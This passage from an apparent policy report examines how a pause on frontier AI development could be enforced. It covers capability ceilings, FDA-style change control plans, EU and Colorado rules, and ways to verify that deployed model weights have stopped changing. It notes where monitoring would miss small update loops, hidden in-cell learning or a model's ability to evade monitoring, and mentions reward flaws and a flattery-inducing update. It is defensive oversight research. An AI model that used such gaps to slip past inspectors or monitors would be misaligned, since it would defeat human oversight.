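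Small updates also make a capability ceiling hard to enforce. On the public version of its index, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. If a model were updated every five hours and each update added 0.02 points, no one could detect a single update, and a month of them would add only about as much as the uncertainty on either side of the score. Evaluators could reduce the error by giving the new version and the reference checkpoint the same questions, so that an unusually easy or hard set affects both.

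An overall score can also miss a large gain in one area. If a company trains its model on programmers' reactions, the model could become much better at finding software flaws while its scores on biology and history stay the same or fall. A ceiling therefore needs separate tests for dangerous capabilities, and some of these tests are becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

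### Combining the limits

Kaplan proposes using several measures together. Companies would keep pre-training loss as an early warning and add a general capability score for finished models. They would also test whether a model can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

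Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of the company's AI research that AI systems do, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computation. These figures describe the company as a whole, so a pause that allowed some updates would still need limits for each model lineage.

Those limits could work together during a six-month pause. On the first day, the developer saves and tests a reference checkpoint. The developer must repeat the full tests after 10²² FLOP of updates, after 30 days, or when the model's answers on a dangerous subject drift too far, whichever comes first. With the figures assumed earlier, the limit on computation would require a test about every six days. Each test compares the new version with the first day's checkpoint, even if later versions have passed. If a version exceeds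 the capability ceiling, the developer returns to the last version that passed and stops updating.

This would require about 30 full tests in six months, and the rule-maker would have to choose a cap, a tolerance for each subject and a ceiling. A full freeze of every copy requires none of these choices, so it suits a six-month pause better. The other limits are more useful for a pause that lasts years.

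## Changes approved in advance: existing rules for products that keep learning

A pause that lasts for years would probably have to allow some updates, and inspectors would struggle to examine each one if a developer made five a day. Medical regulators have a similar problem with software that manufacturers retrain after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

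The FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their effects. The FDA's 2024 version recommends the same three parts and explains each at length.

### The parts of a change control plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

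The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists every change the manufacturer plans to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For the monitor, the change is a lower false-alarm rate with almost no loss of sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects. The description should also explain how often updates will happen, whether all devices will get the same update, and whether people or software will implement them. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

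The next part, the modification protocol, covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, what will trigger retraining, which tests a new version has to pass, and how users will find out about it. The manufacturer must keep the test data away from the people and programs that develop the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

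The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. Suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The lower end of a new version's 95% confidence interval must then be at least 93%. A version that detects 945 of the 1,000 emergencies in the test data, or 94.5%, passes because its interval extends about 1.4 points either side, down to 93.1%. A version that detects 940 fails because its interval extends down to 92.5%.

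The last part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device with versions that each have only one of the changes, and describes the benefits and risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes that look useful separately can do harm together, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

### What still needs a new submission

A manufacturer that has followed the protocol documents a change covered by the plan in its own records and releases it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and changes to the plan generally need one too. The current guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have the devices seized.

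In a second version of the monitor example, retraining doesn't change the false-alarm rate or the sensitivity, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses. The FDA would require a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions.

A general-purpose model can also gain an ability that its developer didn't plan. The monitor's manufacturer wanted to advertise the new ability, so it had a reason to report it. A company has no such commercial reason to report that its coding agent has become better at breaking into computers, so a change control plan for that agent would have to require tests for abilities the company doesn't intend to sell.

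The law also limits how far a series of approved changes can shift the standard for later devices. Many devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become the basis for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. A limit on how far a model may drift from a reference checkpoint could use a similar rule for replacing that checkpoint.

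The FDA has authorised change control plans for devices in all three of its main approval routes, according to Healthcare Dive. An early example is Caption Guidance, which guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, almost three years before the law explicitly provided for such plans.

A plan can also cover updates that software puts into service automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. But the agency says only that it will consider such plans, warns that they are more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update can change. The guidance doesn't name any authorised device that works this way, so it is weak support for deploying new versions without someone approving each one. Cursor's cycle, in which the company tests each checkpoint before deploying it, is closer to what the FDA is used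 to.

### The European and Colorado rules

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the provider set in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

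This gives providers more freedom than the FDA gives device manufacturers. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and lending, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to agree that its planned changes are narrow enough or that its tests would detect a problem.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring system learns from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college near the bottom, the employer will hire few of them, and the system will get almost no evidence of its mistake. A chatbot that learns from its users has the same problem if its flattery drives some people away, because the next version will then learn mostly from those who liked the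 flattery.

The European Union amended the Act on 8 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but did not change these three provisions. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under European Union rules, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The EU's explanation of this exemption doesn't make clear whether months of weight updates count as a design change. The exception for planned changes might not help the provider of such a system, because the changes must be planned in a conformity assessment and the system may never have had one. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a model normally counts as the same model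 after its provider trains it further.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a clause much like the European one. A change that resulted from a system's continued learning was not a substantial modification if the deployer, the organisation using the system, had planned it in its first impact assessment and included it in the technical documentation. On 14 May 2026, before the Act's main duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaces the Act and removes this clause. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law also drops the impact assessments on which the clause depended. The new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

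The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no exception for systems that continue to learn and relies on notice instead of advance planning. Developers must tell deployers about any "material update", which can include a change to a model's parameters if the change is likely to materially affect how the system performs its intended use. They must also keep version identifiers and records of changes for at least three years. If a system contributes to a decision against someone, such as the refusal of a loan, that person can ask which version was used, if the system has a version number.

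These records would be useful for a model that changes several times a day. But the duty to give notice applies only to an update that is itself likely to have a material effect, so a model could drift slowly through many small updates without triggering it.

### Training data that does not exist yet

Advance approval is harder under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Before starting a run large enough to need approval, a developer must report all of its training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. The coalition's technical body can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access to the data.

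A developer can meet these requirements for pre-training because it usually has the data before it starts. In reinforcement learning, it can hand over the practice tasks and the scoring program in advance, but not the model's attempts, which don't exist until the run is under way. The problem is worse for online updating. With the figures assumed earlier, 28 five-hour cycles would reach the reporting threshold if they counted as one run, and the developer would need to hand over the data for all 28 before the first one began. At that point, customers would not have made most of the requests that the data will include, and the versions of the model that will answer them would not exist.

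The parallel treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website has much the same problem. It requires developers to report their training code in advance and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. It also treats 30 days without a reply from the inspectors as approval, but a developer that updates its model every five hours would want to make 144 updates in that time.

Inspectors could instead approve each batch of data after the developer collects it and before the update. The data would remain on-policy, because the model wouldn't change during the review. The reviews would slow the updates, which is hardly a drawback during a pause. If each review took two days, the cycle would last 53 hours instead of five, and the developer could make about 165 updates a year.

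The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. Two billion tokens is roughly 1.5 billion words, which would take one person about 100,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on samples and automatic screening, which can sometimes miss harmful data.

### Approving the procedure instead

The FDA avoids this problem by approving how a manufacturer will collect future data, not the data itself. Scher and colleagues' draft already includes a limited form of advance approval. The coalition's technical body would approve a set of small changes that a developer could make to its training procedure during a run, and the developer would report each change when making it. The drafters could extend this to new data from an approved source.

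The table compares the FDA's monitor with a possible plan for a coding agent during a pause.

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Coding agent updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fewer false alarms | Fewer invalid tool calls and unwanted edits |
| Future data | Signals from the kinds of patient the device is for | Sessions in one product, with a fixed rule for turning users' reactions into rewards |
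| Tests | Sensitivity within a set margin of the original device | Coding, refusals and dangerous abilities within set limits, compared with the first day's checkpoint |
| Response to a failed test | The manufacturer doesn't release the version | The developer restores the last version that passed and stops updating |
| Changes that need new approval | Predicting instability in advance | A different reward or a new source of data |

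Such a plan could fail with a flaw like the one that taught Cursor's Composer to make invalid tool calls. Inspectors who read the training code might well have missed it, since Cursor's own staff had. A limit on invalid calls would have exposed the flaw, but only if someone had thought to include one. Cursor would then have had to stop updating Composer until it got approval for a corrected reward. This would be slower than Cursor's actual fix, but it would prevent the company from changing what its model learns without anyone outside knowing.

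People also need to be able to reject a version that tests well, as OpenAI later accepted it should have done with the GPT-4o update. A change control plan allows this, because the FDA doesn't require manufacturers to make the changes they have planned.

Frequent updates make the tests less reliable. Under the confidence-interval rule in the monitor example, a version whose true sensitivity is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of passing. That may be acceptable for a device retrained once a year. But if a developer tests a new version every five hours and each is exactly at the limit, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first 28 will pass within six days. A rule that stops all updates after the first failure would largely solve this, because the developer couldn't keep trying until a version passed by chance.

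The developer would also need a supply of new test questions. If it uses the same ones every time, its engineers may gradually learn what works on them, and scores will rise even if the model isn't any better or safer. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

Approving the procedure and its stopping rules could therefore replace approving the data, but the protection would be only as good as the tests. Scher and colleagues limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, and approving the training method doesn't change that. A plan for updates during a pause would need to cap computation, so that an ability the tests missed has less time to develop.

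### Why narrow devices are easier to bound

The patient monitor can make only two kinds of mistake: it can miss an emergency or sound a false alarm. If p is the share of monitoring periods with an emergency, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the average harm per period is

p(1 − s) × harm of a miss + (1 − p)f × harm of a false alarm

Suppose there are 100 emergencies in 10,000 periods. The original monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it misses five emergencies and gives 990 false alarms. An updated version with a sensitivity of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would miss seven emergencies and give 495 false alarms. Doctors may disagree about whether that is an improvement, but they know what the tradeoff is. The FDA can set limits on both rates without understanding how the weights have changed.

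Even in a narrow device, average performance can hide harm to a small group of patients. If 5% of emergencies involve patients with a rare condition, sensitivity for that group could fall from 95% to 60% while overall sensitivity fell by only 1.75 points, within the two-point margin. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate. For a monitor, doctors can probably name most of these groups.

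A general-purpose model has no comparable list of mistakes. A coding agent can write almost any text and run many kinds of command, so its developer would need to estimate the harm from every task a user might give it. As a model improves, users also give it new tasks that the developer's old tests may not cover. An agent that becomes good at finding software flaws can also exploit them, whereas the monitor can only sound an alarm or stay silent, whatever it learns.

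The FDA and the parties to a pause also want different things from an update. The FDA accepts changes meant to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, so the pass marks for a device are mostly minimum scores. A monitor that turned out much more accurate than its manufacturer expected would pass easily. In a pause, an unexpectedly large gain in capability might be what the parties wanted to prevent, so a plan would need maximum scores too.

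It may be simplest to exempt narrow medical devices from the pause. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the coalition's technical body make exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for training runs above the usual cap if the body oversees them. Manufacturers could then keep following their own industries' rules.

Among Cursor's models, a change control plan would suit Tab, which only suggests edits, better than Composer, which acts by itself. With either model, though, the company's own records would be the main evidence that it had followed the plan. The FDA relies on such records because it doesn't review each planned change before release, but it can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan. Countries that distrust each other would want to check the model's weights as well as the company's records.

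## Checking that a deployed model's weights have stopped changing

A company that freezes a deployed model claims both that customers are getting answers from the declared weights and that nobody is training a copy of the model or its descendants. Anyone with an account can query the deployed model, but training a private copy leaves evidence only in the chips, the power and data they use, and the people who run them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checks on the computing that a developer declares from the search for undeclared computing, in known data centres or hidden ones.

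### Fingerprints of the weight file

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. On the first day of a freeze, the developer gives inspectors the hash of the reference checkpoint, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the file has the same hash three months later, its contents have not changed. A computer that processes two gigabytes a second can hash a one-terabyte model in a little over eight minutes.

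A hash shows that a file has changed but not by how much, so it suits a full freeze better than a limit on drift. The hash also changes if the developer rounds the weights before serving the model. The developer would therefore have to register a hash for every format it uses and show that each file is a rounded copy of the reference checkpoint.

A model can learn something new while its weight file still matches the released one, because the chips may be using numbers that the file doesn't contain. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models whose released file stores each weight as one of 16 codes. Many slightly different weights round to the same code, and the method trains the served weights only within the range that rounds to their released codes. On a model with 27 billion weights, all of the roughly 24 billion constrained this way still rounded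 to the values in the released file. Across several models, the method taught 83% to 99% of a set of facts.

Storing the update in a separate file is meant to keep the certified file available as a reference, and it lets the operator remove the update. But the served model behaves differently from the released one, and Liu, Lu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the released model still hold for it. Inspectors therefore need a fingerprint of everything the chips load, including any separate updates.

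### Reports from secure hardware

Some processors can check their own software as they start up and sign a statement, called an attestation, of what they have loaded. An attestation that includes the hash of the weights would show which weights file the machine serving customers had loaded. Baker and colleagues also describe certificates that would tie each output to a particular model and input. A limited open-source version already exists.

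An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Between rival states, inspectors from one might also have to rely on chips that the other had designed or made.

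### Re-running logged answers

Inspectors can also take a random sample of logged requests and answers, run the declared weights on the same text, and compare the results. To protect the weights from theft, they could do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the inspectors secure while the developer controls what information leaves.

Exact agreement between outputs is hard to get even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on its design and on how many other requests it is handling. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then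 differs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one request 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

Their own method allows for this noise. A language model gives every possible token a score, and the serving software commonly adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If inspectors know the seed from which the software generated its random numbers, they can recreate them. For each token in the logged answer, they calculate

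gap = highest total under the declared weights − total of the logged token

Suppose the totals are 5.4 for one token, 5.3 for another and 2.4 for a third. If the log contains the token with 5.4, the gap is zero. The token with 5.3 gives a gap of 0.1, which rounding could easily explain, while the token with 2.4 gives a gap of 3.0, which rounding probably couldn't explain. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens. At each step they feed in the logged answer so far, so one different token doesn't affect the later comparisons.

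When nobody had changed the model, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from one whose weights had only four bits each. A subtler change, in how precisely the model stored its record of the conversation, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so an inspector who ran one test every hour would get a false alarm about every four days and could respond by testing a larger sample. With one of the three models, the smallest changes became hard to detect when the inspectors used different chips from the provider. Using the same hardware and software as the provider solved this.

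The check takes little computation. Re-running 10,000 tokens through a model with 30 billion active weights takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could do in less than a second, although holding a terabyte of weights takes more than a dozen H100s. A bigger concern is that the method might not detect a few gradient updates. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on rounding, sampling errors and software bugs, but not on further training. Even after minor changes of those kinds, over 95% of tokens often stayed the same, so detecting a small update might take a very large sample, though a busy service produces more than enough text for one.

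A freeze agreement could also remove much of the noise by requiring exactly repeatable inference. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to this and conclude that fairly straightforward methods can eliminate each one. Under such a requirement, the developer would have to explain any difference at all.

In principle, inspectors could replace the comparison with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the declared weights produced an answer, which they can check without seeing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a model with 13 billion weights, one such system would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer.

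### Tests that need no cooperation

Customers can test for changes themselves if a service returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each token's log probability over an earlier set of replies (aᵢ) and a later set (bᵢ), then calculate the mean difference across n tokens:

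S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.26 and another's from −2.30 to −2.26, S is 0.05. Shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and counting how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much tests whether noise could explain this.

On 290 altered versions of five small open models, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Given an altered and an unaltered model, it rated the altered one as more different about 91.5% of the time. Training only a small set of added weights was harder to detect because it changed the model much less. Hourly testing for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test based on exam questions.

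Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details. The test can't distinguish new weights from changes that a freeze would normally allow, such as new chips, serving software or instructions. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a user sees only the answers.

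The monitoring looked for sudden jumps compared with each service's usual variation. A model that its developer updates every five hours would vary all the time, so during a freeze, comparing each day's replies with those from the first day would work better. An alarm would be a reason to re-run logged answers with the declared weights.

### How training differs from serving customers

None of these tests can reveal a private copy. To find one, inspectors have to work out whether the company is using any of its chips for training.

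Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference. It also processes many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. A model answering a customer writes one token at a time, so the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

Training also needs more memory than serving, because the chips have to store the gradient and usually running averages of earlier gradients. A common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, not counting intermediate results, while serving takes two. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is about 480 gigabytes instead of 60.

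Training and serving differ even more in network traffic. Machines training a model typically process different examples and then combine their gradients, so each step can involve sending a number for every weight. Customers' requests and answers are tiny by comparison. The article on chip-use verification in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips can serve models but not train them on a large scale.

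A bandwidth limit would do much less to stop small updates than to stop pre-training. If a machine has to send a full gradient for a trillion weights, about two terabytes, over a link that carries 25 gigabits a second, each step takes almost 11 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 steps of pre-training would take two years, but an update cycle with ten steps would take less than two hours.

A large training run also makes electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) similarly describes training as running near full power for days or months, with sudden drops, and inference demand as irregular.

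Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this rhythm with a meter that reads a facility's power at least twice a second. In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could perform worse in a real data centre.

A sensor on each chip can detect much shorter periods of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip doing permitted work. A program learned the pattern of this work and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of training. On the test day, Kimpson inserted 188 periods of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, into ordinary inference. The program detected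 all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's reliability depends on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the monitor raised almost constant alarms during that activity. Other flaws in the recording made the monitor miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to control how the recording is made. Kimpson also reviews studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, whose programs learned from labelled examples and recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Their detection rates fell sharply in some tests where the operator tried to disguise the training.

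### Why learning from live use is harder to find

Facility-level checks work best on a long training run that occupies most of a data centre. Online reinforcement learning looks different because the company collects most of its data by serving customers. Only the update step looks like training. The rest of the time, the chips process requests and generate answers as they would during a freeze, and the software keeps logs that the company may also need for billing or safety.

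With the figures assumed earlier, a thousand H100s at full speed would finish each update step in about six minutes and then be free for almost five hours. In a company with 100,000 such chips, inspectors would be looking for six minutes of training on 1% of them.

A facility meter would probably miss this six-minute burst. The method by Kimpson and colleagues aims to pick out a large run from smaller background jobs. Their simulated data centre always has eight such training and fine-tuning jobs running, which together account for a tenth of peak power. A probe on every chip should detect the burst, but at the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's experiment, 100,000 probes would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but it would clearly have to fall a great deal.

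Baker and colleagues also propose compute accounting, in which inspectors measure the chips' total use and check that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. The inspectors have to estimate how efficiently the chips should be running, because training commonly achieves only about half of a chip's theoretical maximum. Even a small error in that estimate could hide the whole update loop.

Neither proposal is designed to detect a loop this small. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of chips for several months, and Scher and colleagues' draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Checking that a developer makes no updates at all is therefore harder than the inspectors' task in either proposal.

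Updating from use is in one respect easier to find than other small-scale training, because the new weights have to reach the machines that serve customers. A frozen service needs to load weights only when a machine starts or restarts, so a developer would struggle to explain regular deliveries of new ones. Even a file containing only the changes to Composer 2's weights would be about 50 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which could provide evidence of deliveries from another site. A private copy that never serves customers would not need these deliveries.

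Inspectors could also reduce what they have to interpret by restricting what the chips do. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the operator to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors then confirm that those chips stay off. During a freeze, a developer could keep enough chips running to serve its customers, with slow connections between them, and switch off the rest. This would be expensive and would also stop any research that the pause allows.

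### Which checks are ready

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters inside chips that measure total computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Software that recognises training from data-centre records has reached 95% accuracy, but only with the operator's cooperation. In a later survey of 20 checks and controls on inference, Ansari found that 15 had commercial building blocks already in use, but none was adequate against a capable state that was running the model.

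| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The file is identical to the reference checkpoint | In routine use |
| Log-probability test | The service's outputs have changed | Works today where services return log probabilities |
| Re-running logged answers | The answers fit the declared weights | Working software, but no results for small updates |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which file a machine loaded | Building blocks on sale, but not secure enough for rival states |
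| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared weights produced an answer | Research systems, far too slow |
| Facility power meter | A large training run is under way | Meters exist, but researchers have tested the detection method only in simulation |
| Current probe on a chip | A short period of training on that chip | Prototype, tested on one chip with a small model |
| Network taps | Data moving between machines doesn't fit the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still need development |
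| Counters inside chips | How much computation a chip has done | No working prototype suitable for inspections |

A regulator could probably check today that a company's public model has stopped changing, if the company supplied the weights, logs and random seeds. Checking that the company isn't still updating private copies would depend heavily on its honesty, because the methods that could detect a small update loop are prototypes at best.

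### What company records and staff would add

A power meter can show that chips are training but not what they are training. Job records can show which checkpoint a job started from, which data it read and where it saved the result. Inspectors could then distinguish an update to the frozen model from permitted training, such as that of a small medical model. If the records included the hashes of each checkpoint and its parent, inspectors could also trace the whole lineage.

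The company writes these records itself, so inspectors would need to compare them with independent evidence. They could check the recorded chip-hours against electricity meters. They could also pick random segments of a declared training job, rerun them from the saved checkpoints, and see whether they get nearly the same weights. In a longer pause that allowed some updates, this would help them check a running total or a limit on drift.

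Staff can provide evidence that no sensor can, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and an employee can help without knowing of any violation. For example, an engineer might notice that a training job from last Tuesday is missing from the company's declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors secure, so that the company can't tell who has reported something. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not yet ready for use.

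Nobody knows how well such programmes would work against a determined company or state, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A new pre-training run normally takes a large team and months of work. Once a company has built an update loop, a few engineers could probably keep it going, so fewer people would be able to report it. A report is more likely if the loop updates a public product, because testers, support staff and customers may notice that a supposedly frozen model keeps changing.
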